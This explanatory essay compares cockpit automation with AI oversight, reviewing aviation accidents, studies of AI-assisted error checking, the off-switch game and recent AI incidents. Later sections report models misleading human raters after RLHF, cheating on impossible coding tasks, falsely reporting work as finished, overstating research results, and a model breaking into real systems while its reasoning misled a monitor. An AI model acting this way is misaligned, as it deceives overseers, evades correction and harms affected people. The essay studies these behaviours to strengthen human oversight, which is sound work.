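The evening before the Lion Air crash, a third pilot happened to be in the plane's cockpit. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that he recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know about it.

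After the crash, regulators told pilots to use the same switches. The Ethiopian crew discussed them, and the flight data suggest they used them to cut the power. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The data also suggest the power was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then acted again. Knowing which switches to use was not enough once the aircraft had become so hard to control.

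The committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and the Federal Aviation Administration's poor oversight. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never push the nose down harder than pilots can counter by pulling back.

### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

The automated system gave the correct instructions before the mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 were on course to collide. Both had TCAS, a system that exchanges signals between two aircraft and gives their pilots opposite instructions, so that one climbs and the other descends. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed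 them to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The Russian crew knew the instructions conflicted and followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

German investigators faulted the controller's late instruction and the Russian crew's decision to continue descending after a TCAS instruction to climb. They also faulted the air traffic control company for letting one controller work alone at night while a colleague rested. International rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators later clarified that pilots should follow TCAS when its instructions conflict with a controller's.

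This rule makes sense because TCAS coordinates both aircraft, while the controller did not know what instructions either crew had received from it. But a general rule that pilots should trust the automation would have been disastrous on the 737 MAX. Designers and regulators have to decide whether people or automation should have priority for each function, based on which has better information and what happens if that information is wrong.

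### Which flying skills pilots keep

The Air France copilots' difficulties raise the question of whether automation had weakened their skills, which Bainbridge also asked about plant operators. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, in routine and unusual situations with different amounts of automation. The researchers graded the pilots' flying and asked them what they were thinking about.

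The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

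This suggests that pilots need to practise working out what is wrong, as well as using the controls, to be ready for a handoff. But the study was small, and the link with wandering minds does not prove that inattention caused the loss of skill. The pilots also knew researchers were testing them, so they were probably less surprised by problems than the Air France crew.

### The case for cockpit automation

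Accident reports are a biased sample because they contain little about flights where automation prevented a crash. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said after the Asiana investigation that "automation has made aviation safer," according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014).

Flying has become much safer as automation has spread. In *Airline safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. But over the same decades, engines became more reliable, weather forecasts improved, airlines trained crews to work together better, and investigators' recommendations removed many known hazards, so we can't tell from this trend how much of the improvement came from automation. Comparing newer aircraft with older ones has a similar problem, since the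 airlines that can afford new aircraft may also have better training and maintenance.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014, provides more direct evidence. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground until the system pulled it up. The Air Force credited the system with saving at least seven pilots in its first five years of service.

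An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the system had to act by itself. Like MCAS, it can take control without the pilot's approval, but its pilots know about it and can override it. Its designers made it wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with normal flying. It then hands the aircraft back with wings level and nose up, whereas the Air France copilots took over in turbulence without reliable airspeed readings.

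### Flying with fewer pilots

If automation can do more of the flying, airlines could save money by having fewer pilots at the controls. EASA commissioned research on two versions of this idea. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, the flight has only one pilot.

In 2025, the researchers concluded that current cockpit designs did not allow them to show that extended minimum-crew operations would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A pilot flying alone might fall asleep or become ill, and would have no one to check for mistakes. The resting pilot might be too drowsy to help immediately after waking. Better cockpits might solve these problems, but the conclusion puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot.

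The accidents give some support to this caution. The Air France captain took more than a minute and a half to return, and then had to make sense of an aircraft that had already stalled. Other crew members noticed what the pilot flying had missed. On the China Airlines flight, the first officer warned the captain that the aircraft was banking. On the Air France flight, the second copilot told his colleague several times to descend, and the BEA judged that his corrections, though imprecise, would have been enough to manage the situation in the short term. Neither warning prevented the loss of control, but the third pilot on the earlier Lion Air flight did save the aircraft. A second person is therefore useful but unreliable, and airlines should be sure that a machine can do the same work before they remove that person.

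### What aviation has that most AI deployments lack

Airline pilots must hold licences and keep passing tests. The captain of the China Airlines 747 had practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial training, and had passed two simulator checks and a route check in 1984. This preparation didn't prevent his mistakes. Most people who supervise an AI system at work have no comparable training, and their employers rarely test whether they can recognise its failures.

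Manufacturers also have to show regulators that an aircraft is safe before it can carry passengers. The 737 MAX shows that this process can fail when regulators accept a poor assumption about pilots. But regulators could also ground the aircraft, and US regulators did so for 20 months while Boeing changed it. Some AI products, such as medical devices, need similar approval, but most don't. AI companies also often replace their models within months.

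Annex 13, an international agreement, requires an investigation when an airliner crashes. After Air France 447 crashed, search teams took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres deep in the Atlantic. The recovered recorders held 1,300 kinds of flight data and two hours of cockpit sound. The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, some of them before it had the recorders. Under European law, these recommendations do not imply blame or liability. Most AI system failures lead to no such public investigation, so other organisations have less chance to learn from them.

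Finally, each automatic system on an aircraft has a limited set of known functions. An autothrottle controls thrust, and its engineers can list its modes, simulate its failures and write a procedure for each. Pilots can still misunderstand it, as the Asiana crew did, but investigators can identify the mode the crew misunderstood and recommend a change to the design or training. An AI agent that writes software or answers open-ended questions can make mistakes that its developers haven't listed, and its supervisor may have no procedure to follow when it does.

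## Whether AI assistance helps people catch AI errors

A supervisor who has no procedure for checking an AI agent's work can ask another AI system for help. But AI models tend to make similar mistakes, so the helper is more likely to be wrong when the agent is wrong, which is when the supervisor most needs help. Three studies since October 2025, all co-authored by Rishub Jain, measured how often people catch AI errors with and without such help.

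### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated their majority label as the truth. An AI system also checked each sentence 50 times. Each time, it split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its final answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

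The AI system was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Paid raters, who had no special training in fact-checking but could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers kept the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority verdict otherwise.

The gain came from 280 sentences. The second row of this table follows from the other two:

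| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,346 (82.2%) |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |

Using people for the 280 doubtful sentences adds 31 correct answers, or 1.6% of the total. People's accuracy was 11 points lower on these sentences than on the rest, while the AI's was 32 points lower.

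### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers next asked whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. They divided a pool of raters into ten groups. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work. These are the scores of individual raters in three of the groups:

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
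|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures. Quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them more when it was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this loss over-reliance. It occurred even though raters had been warned, in a tutorial and on screen, that the AI could be mistaken. In a separate trial, offering to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right did not reduce over-reliance either.

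Quotations may have worked better because raters could judge them for themselves. A program had confirmed that each appeared in the search results, and a real quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. A tenth group saw two complete AI arguments, one for each verdict, in a simple form of debate. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they did no better than raters without help. The two arguments gave them a lot to read, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

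The best kind of help depends on which cases people see. If the effects in the table held for all 1,918 sentences, where the AI is right 87.7% of the time, showing the reasoning and verdict would raise raters' accuracy by about 11 points, and quotations alone would raise it by about 7. On the doubtful sentences, where the AI is wrong 40% of the time, quotations alone raise accuracy by 6 points and the fuller version by only 2.5. A company that tested its assistant on ordinary cases could therefore choose the wrong design for the doubtful cases it sends to people.

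### What changed with practice

To measure the effect on the whole system, Jain and colleagues collected enough ratings with quotations to take a majority vote on each doubtful sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of these sentences, and the system's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

Practice probably accounts for some of the rise to 91.3%, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters individually got 74.1% of the doubtful sentences right, up from 67.3%. Routing in that round scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations, so the quotations no longer made a meaningful difference. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. The comparison between the ten groups is better evidence for quotations than the rise to 91.3%, but it may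 apply only to people fairly new to the task.

The researchers also chose and tested the 62% threshold on the same sentences, which may have made routing look better than it is. Several other thresholds also beat the AI, and 62% worked again with new ratings in the later round. But that round reused the same sentences and AI verdicts, so the method still needs a test on new ones. Every form of help also made raters take longer over each sentence.

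### A wider range of questions

Xu and colleagues tested whether the approach works beyond fact-checking. They drew questions from nine collections, including science exams, long stories, logic puzzles, web research and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. At least three of the 420 paid participants also answered each question. The researchers dropped a collection on which the AI scored 98.3%, used 40% of the remaining questions to set their routing rules, and tested the rules on the other 952.

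The AI alone was right on 68.9% of these questions, and the majority answer from people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four questions. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so it can't distinguish a slight benefit from none.

Even perfect selection between the people's answers and the AI's would have reached only about 78% accuracy, because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, while the reverse was true on about 28%. A router that chose the people's answers equally often in both situations would have lost about three right answers for each one it gained.

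The AI's confidence did not identify the 8.9%. The questions it was unsure about were usually hard for people too. On 122 of the questions it was least confident about, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 35.2% of the time, so there was no reason to expect that sending such questions to people would help.

On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating confidence and scored each by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. All 39 scored close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

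The researchers also showed one group the AI's two most likely answers to the 122 doubtful questions, each with a short explanation. Their individual accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without help. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. People mostly did better by accepting the AI's correct answers, and there is little sign that they became better at spotting its errors.

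### Splitting up a question and losing it

Another group received help based on factored cognition. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and answered them. It sent any that it answered with less than 80% confidence to a person, then combined all the answers.

This method worked when the parts were separate facts that people could look up. It got 11 of 20 web research questions right, compared with nine for unaided people and six for the AI alone. It did badly on advanced science questions, which require several kinds of expert knowledge at once. It got all 17 deception transcripts wrong, while the AI alone got 14 right and the unaided majority got nine.

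In one transcript, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the case into ten questions on subjects such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 questions about topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered them all with high confidence, so none went to the person. None of the questions in either case was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

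GPT-5-mini had divided up the conversation's subject but left out the question people had to answer about it. Even with better instructions, deception may be hard to find this way. For example, a link can look normal in a list of gardening tips and become suspicious only when someone considers what the user asked for.

This failure involved one model, one set of instructions and very few transcripts. Shi and colleagues later used a version in which the model stated the overall aim and explained how each part related to it. On 106 transcripts from one of the same collections, people with this help were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 61% for people without it.

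### Tasks from AI safety

Shi and colleagues chose eight collections of tasks that resemble the supervision of AI. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, whether an AI's last message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three raters judged each of the 3,957 items without help, and others did so with help. The researchers compared them with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These are the results for Sonnet and the majority of unaided raters:

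| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and people on 62.5%, while always picking the correct answer when either had it would reach 78.0%. The room for improvement is large partly because the researchers accepted only task collections on which a test model scored below 70%.

The routing rules achieved very little of the possible gain. The researchers tested 260 combinations of task collection, confidence measure, method of adjusting the confidence, and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they counted only the rule that performed best on the test items. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the AI and the people. Some rules did help, and one gained 0.9 points over Sonnet alone across all the test items, out of a possible 12.1.

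Sonnet repeated many of its errors each time it answered, which made them hard to find. On 39 unsafe household tasks, raters correctly refused, but Sonnet gave the same wrong verdict in all five of its answers. A rule that measured Sonnet's confidence by how often its answers agreed therefore kept its verdict over the raters' correct one on all 39 tasks.

Shi and colleagues also tried routing by the content of the question. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people were good at spotting manipulation and everyday fraud, while the AI was better with technical threats and departures from instructions. Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into written rules, which another model, GPT-5.4-mini, applied to each question. On average, this was no better than using that model's own answers for every question. It gained about 5 points on a collection of possibly deceptive messages but lost about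 7 on questions about different cultures. The patterns may be real, but they did not transfer well to new tasks.

### Help that hid the errors

The study included two kinds of help. Some raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. Others worked with Gemini on a question that it had divided into parts. These are the majority scores, with the figures for cases where the model was right calculated from the others:

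| | Model right | Model wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 76.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Three suggested answers from Sonnet | 83.6% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 77.8% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Question divided by Gemini | 89.3% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items. When people saw its suggestions, the share of all items that they got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to 7.1%. Even choosing perfectly between their answers and Sonnet's would therefore have scored 72.4% instead of 78.0%.

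In one conversation, for example, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and the assistant chose one that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about it. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included both the right answer and a wrong one, that the assistant had been truthful. Two of the three raters who saw these suggestions chose the wrong answer.

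For possibly deceptive messages where Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but another suggestion was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a suggestion picked the right one. Raters did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they can't simply have followed its ranking. The wrong answers may have come with more convincing reasons.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot confirm from their records that they assigned people at random, so raters with help may have differed from those without it. On two collections, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people. The researchers also found that, in one collection, they had at first counted more than twice as many ratings per question for unaided people as for people with help. Combining more ratings made the unaided group's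 answers more accurate, so help looked harmful until the researchers removed the extra ratings.

Much of the drop is still most likely a real effect, because it was about the same size with two models and two kinds of help. It also agrees with Jain and colleagues' better-controlled comparison, in which showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict reduced their accuracy from 61.5% to about 45% when the AI was wrong.

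### Why routing worked for fact-checking

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People's majority | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Effect of routing | +1.6 points | +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

How well people did when the AI was unsure mattered more than the gap between people and AI, which cannot explain the difference because it was smallest in Shi and colleagues' study. In Jain and colleagues' study, people were 11 points better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about, while in Xu and colleagues' study they were slightly worse when the AI was unsure. In Shi and colleagues' study, the result depended on the task. When Sonnet's five answers were divided and only one side was right, people were right in 33 cases and Sonnet in 17 on cultural knowledge. On reasoning puzzles, people were right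 in 11 cases and Sonnet in 17.

The later studies also had some success with facts. On web research questions, routing gained 1.6 points in Xu and colleagues' study, a difference of only three questions. In Shi and colleagues' study, it gained up to 5 points with Sonnet but almost nothing with Gemini, which was already right on 89% of the questions. The contrast between the three studies is therefore partly one between fact-finding and other tasks. The testing also differed, since only Jain and colleagues set their threshold on the same items they used to measure its success.

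It is harder to say why facts suit this approach. One possible reason is that people who search the web may find a page the AI missed, while those reading a suspicious conversation see only what the AI has already seen. Another is that newer models may repeat the same wrong answer more consistently than the older Gemini model that Jain and colleagues used, which would make their errors harder to detect by comparing answers. None of the studies tested either explanation, but researchers could repeat the fact-checking experiment with a newer model and randomly allow only some raters to search the web.

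### Why human judgement limits alignment

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), argue that these difficulties affect the whole effort to make AI systems behave as people want. Developers rely on human judgement to select training data, learn what people prefer, audit finished systems and oversee them at work. If people judge badly at any of these stages, they can train a system to behave badly or fail to notice that it does. Voudouris and colleagues name five weaknesses in human supervision:

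- People's judgements are biased and change with the context.
- People hold different values and disagree about them.
- They have limited attention and can check only so much.
- They are limited in their ability to work out what would have happened under other circumstances.
- They can't verify work that is beyond their expertise.

Voudouris and colleagues conclude that the main task is to strengthen human judgement so that it stays reliable as AI systems take on more and harder work. They want psychology and the social sciences to play a major part. The experiments support their concern, because several kinds of help that should have strengthened people's judgement made them worse at correcting the AI. But the experiments mainly test attention and expertise, since most of the questions had an agreed answer.

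The clearest exception is Shi and colleagues' collection of preferred replies, where the right answer was the reply a particular user had liked better. Unaided raters matched the user's choice 46% of the time and Sonnet matched it 53% of the time, both close to chance. The raters did not see the earlier conversation, but the result suggests that judging on someone else's behalf can be hard.

One objection is that developers could train an AI system to predict human ratings and let it do most of the rating. People are the source of information about human values, but that doesn't mean they have to judge every answer. Jain and colleagues accept that AI may take over much of this work, but reply that people would still have to train and test the AI raters, and that a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the process. Developers would then need fewer human judgements, but each would influence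 many more decisions, so a mistake would do more damage.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which considers using AI agents to do alignment research, argues that human approval does not show that work is correct when the task is hard to supervise. It adds that debate and recursive reward modelling may not solve the problem, because they lack a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors. Majority voting has the same weakness. Among raters who saw quotations, it raised accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 75.1% to 84.5%, but only because different people made different mistakes.

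### A test with systems far above human ability

Shi and colleagues say that their experiments do not show what will happen with superhuman systems. They expect AI help will have to make errors easier to detect, perhaps by producing evidence, tests or small claims that people can check.

Researchers could test this with problems that are too hard for the raters but have answers a program can verify, such as mathematical proofs and computer code. They would collect right and wrong solutions from several models, from one at about the raters' own level to one far above it. The wrong solutions should include many that the model gave with high confidence, because routing by confidence would miss those. The researchers would then randomly assign raters to one of four conditions:

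- no help
- evidence and tests, without a verdict
- a verdict with reasons
- the rater's own judgement first, then the evidence

The raters should work for several weeks, because Jain and colleagues found that the value of help changed with practice. The main measures would be the share of wrong solutions raters catch and the share of right ones they reject. The researchers should choose any routing rule using a separate set of problems. They should also test the model alone to see whether the raters add anything.

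If unaided raters catch 20% of the wrong solutions, the researchers would need about 300 wrong solutions in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would have to produce about 30,000 solutions to supply them, so for the strongest models the researchers might have to plant some errors.

The case for using AI to support human judgement would be much stronger if raters with evidence kept catching more errors than unaided raters as models improved, without rejecting many more correct solutions. If that advantage disappeared once models were far more capable than the raters, developers would need safeguards that don't depend on a person recognising the error.

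Work that no program can check would need a separate study. For example, researchers could ask people to judge plans for scientific experiments, with and without AI help, then carry out the experiments to see which plans worked.

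## Whether the machine's own reports can be relied on

Most supervisors can't run an experiment to check every claim an AI system makes, so they rely partly on its own reports of how confident it is, what it did and whether that worked. Shared control, including Horvitz's rule for when to ask a person, assumes that these reports are accurate.

### The cost of overconfidence

In the email example, the program should ask the user if the probability that she wants a meeting is between about 0.31 and 0.82. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, but the program estimates 0.9. With the same invented utilities, its options compare as follows:

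| | Expected utility if the probability were 0.9 | Actual expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Asking | 0.845 | 0.83 |
| Acting | 0.91 | 0.64 |

The program acts, so the user gets 0.64 instead of the 0.83 she would have got if it had asked her a question. For messages like this one, she would be just as well off with a program that did nothing.

Underconfidence does less harm here. If the true probability is 0.9 and the program estimates 0.6, it asks, and the user gets 0.845 instead of 0.91, a loss about a third as large as the one from overconfidence. She can also recognize the problem from the program's repeated needless questions, whereas an overconfident program doesn't ask, so she finds out only from the results.

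Designers can make the program more cautious by assigning a lower utility to unwanted actions, which protects people when the program is moderately overconfident but not when it is extremely overconfident. If an unwanted action has a utility of −10 instead of 0.1, the program should act only when the probability that the action is wanted is above about 0.986. But a program that estimates this probability as 0.99 when it is really 0.6 will still act, with an actual expected utility of −3.4.

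### A machine that can disable its off switch

An overconfident machine may also have a reason to resist correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually can't achieve that goal once it is off, so disabling the switch may serve the goal. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain how good a particular action would be for her. It can take the action without her approval, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

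Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot asks, and she approves the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, asking is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

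Real people make mistakes. If she errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, and p is at least 0.5, the robot gains by asking only if

e < 1 − p

With these payoffs, the robot should ask only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

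The condition gives the wrong answer if the robot is overconfident. Suppose p is really 0.6, the robot estimates 0.9, and the person errs 20% of the time. By the robot's calculation, acting is worth 8 and asking 7, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and asking 4, so it should have asked the person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They described the robot's estimate of the action's value by a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of asking is then

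σ² × S − |μ| × C

where S measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the action's true value, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. A very confident robot has a small σ², so the second term tends to win and the robot doesn't ask. They concluded that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even a small chance of a user answering wrongly can make it better for an assistant to act without asking. In the example, an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure she would like it. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, and 40.5 − 41e if it is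 wrong with probability e. The assistant should therefore ask only if e is below about 1.2%. The threshold is so low because wrongly rejecting a good hotel loses far more value, on average, than wrongly accepting a bad one.

One reply is that the assistant is right to ignore an unreliable answer when it has good reason to be confident. Neth accepts this for an assistant with reasonable starting beliefs, but points out that designers wanted machines to defer because human preferences are hard to specify. If deference depends on the machine's starting beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had already worked out how the robot will act for any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

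The game also assumes that the robot describes its proposal accurately. If the description makes a bad action look good, the person will approve it more often, and her error rate will rise without her knowing.

### What training on approval can reward

Alignment researchers worry that ordinary training on human ratings could have this effect, because raters also approve wrong answers when they miss the mistake.

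Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The researchers compared the models before and after training designed to increase human approval. These are the shares of wrong answers that people accepted:

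| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that when the reward was based on chatbot users' preferences, approval rose by 9.4 points and correctness fell by 1.8 points.

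The students judging the programs spent slightly longer on those from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem was what the training rewarded.

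The models had only about seven billion parameters and are long out of date. Judges with more time might have caught more errors, and the programming reward was a stand-in for human approval, based on simple tests that people had written in a pilot study. The experiment shows that training can make errors harder to catch without developers intending it, but not how often this happens with current models.

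Later work suggests two other ways training on approval could make reports less reliable. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate one that expresses doubt, so models learn to sound sure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models learn to treat a person's challenge as a sign that their answer was wrong. If a supervisor asks "Are you sure?", the model may then withdraw a correct answer.

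Developers may be able to change which behavior training rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers intended. An AI system, rather than people, supplied the feedback. The paper leaves tasks without automatic checks to future research, but supervisors depend most on a model's reports for those tasks.

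### Misleading results without scheming

AISI researchers apply the same concern to safety research itself in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that even if the agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal), this plan could lead developers to release a dangerous system by mistake.

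The argument starts from research tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding whether good results on honesty tests mean that a model will be honest in real use. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. As agents become more capable, some of their arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

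Combining results creates a further problem, even if each result is sound. Suppose ten studies all find a model safe, and each would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would miss one would be about one in ten million. But if they shared an assumption that had a 5% chance of being false, and all ten would fail if it were, the chance would be at least 5%, almost half a million times as high. The numbers are invented, but agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions too.

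In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. With a dangerous AI system, people might discover the mistake only after releasing the system.

The AISI researchers cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already misreport their work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 29% of attempts falsely reported that it had finished. The researchers add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

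Wen and colleagues' results support the claim that training on approval leaves errors that people miss. The claim about unfamiliar mistakes is consistent with the evidence that people and machines do better together when their mistakes differ, because that advantage is greatest when the person works out her own answer. A reviewer who only reads the machine's work can miss an unfamiliar mistake that she would never have made herself. The argument includes no estimate of how many serious errors would get past review, so it supports caution about the plan but doesn't show that the plan would fail.

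### Recent reports that misled people

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI described an experiment in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a better way of training AI and then wrote up their own research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The better result achieved 15% of the improvement from a recent human-invented method that the models had never seen. Both write-ups overstated the results by presenting chance variation as progress, and they said little about the earlier work they drew on.

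The models' records of their reasoning show that both recognised their approach would inflate the scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but the practical result for a supervisor is much the same. The write-ups were not directly untrue, so looking for false statements would not have been enough, and the researchers had to check every result themselves.

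The reasoning a model writes as it works can also mislead people. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They often wrote in their reasoning that their targets were part of a simulation, and in July Anthropic had reported that they appeared to believe this. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

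The change followed experiments with the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

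Mythos 5's reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's new AI monitors, which reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. Anthropic found that this monitor would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Other safeguards, including monitors that can block actions as they happen, would have caught the incident.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in the Mythos 5 incident and no goal beyond the assigned task. In a simulation of the incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

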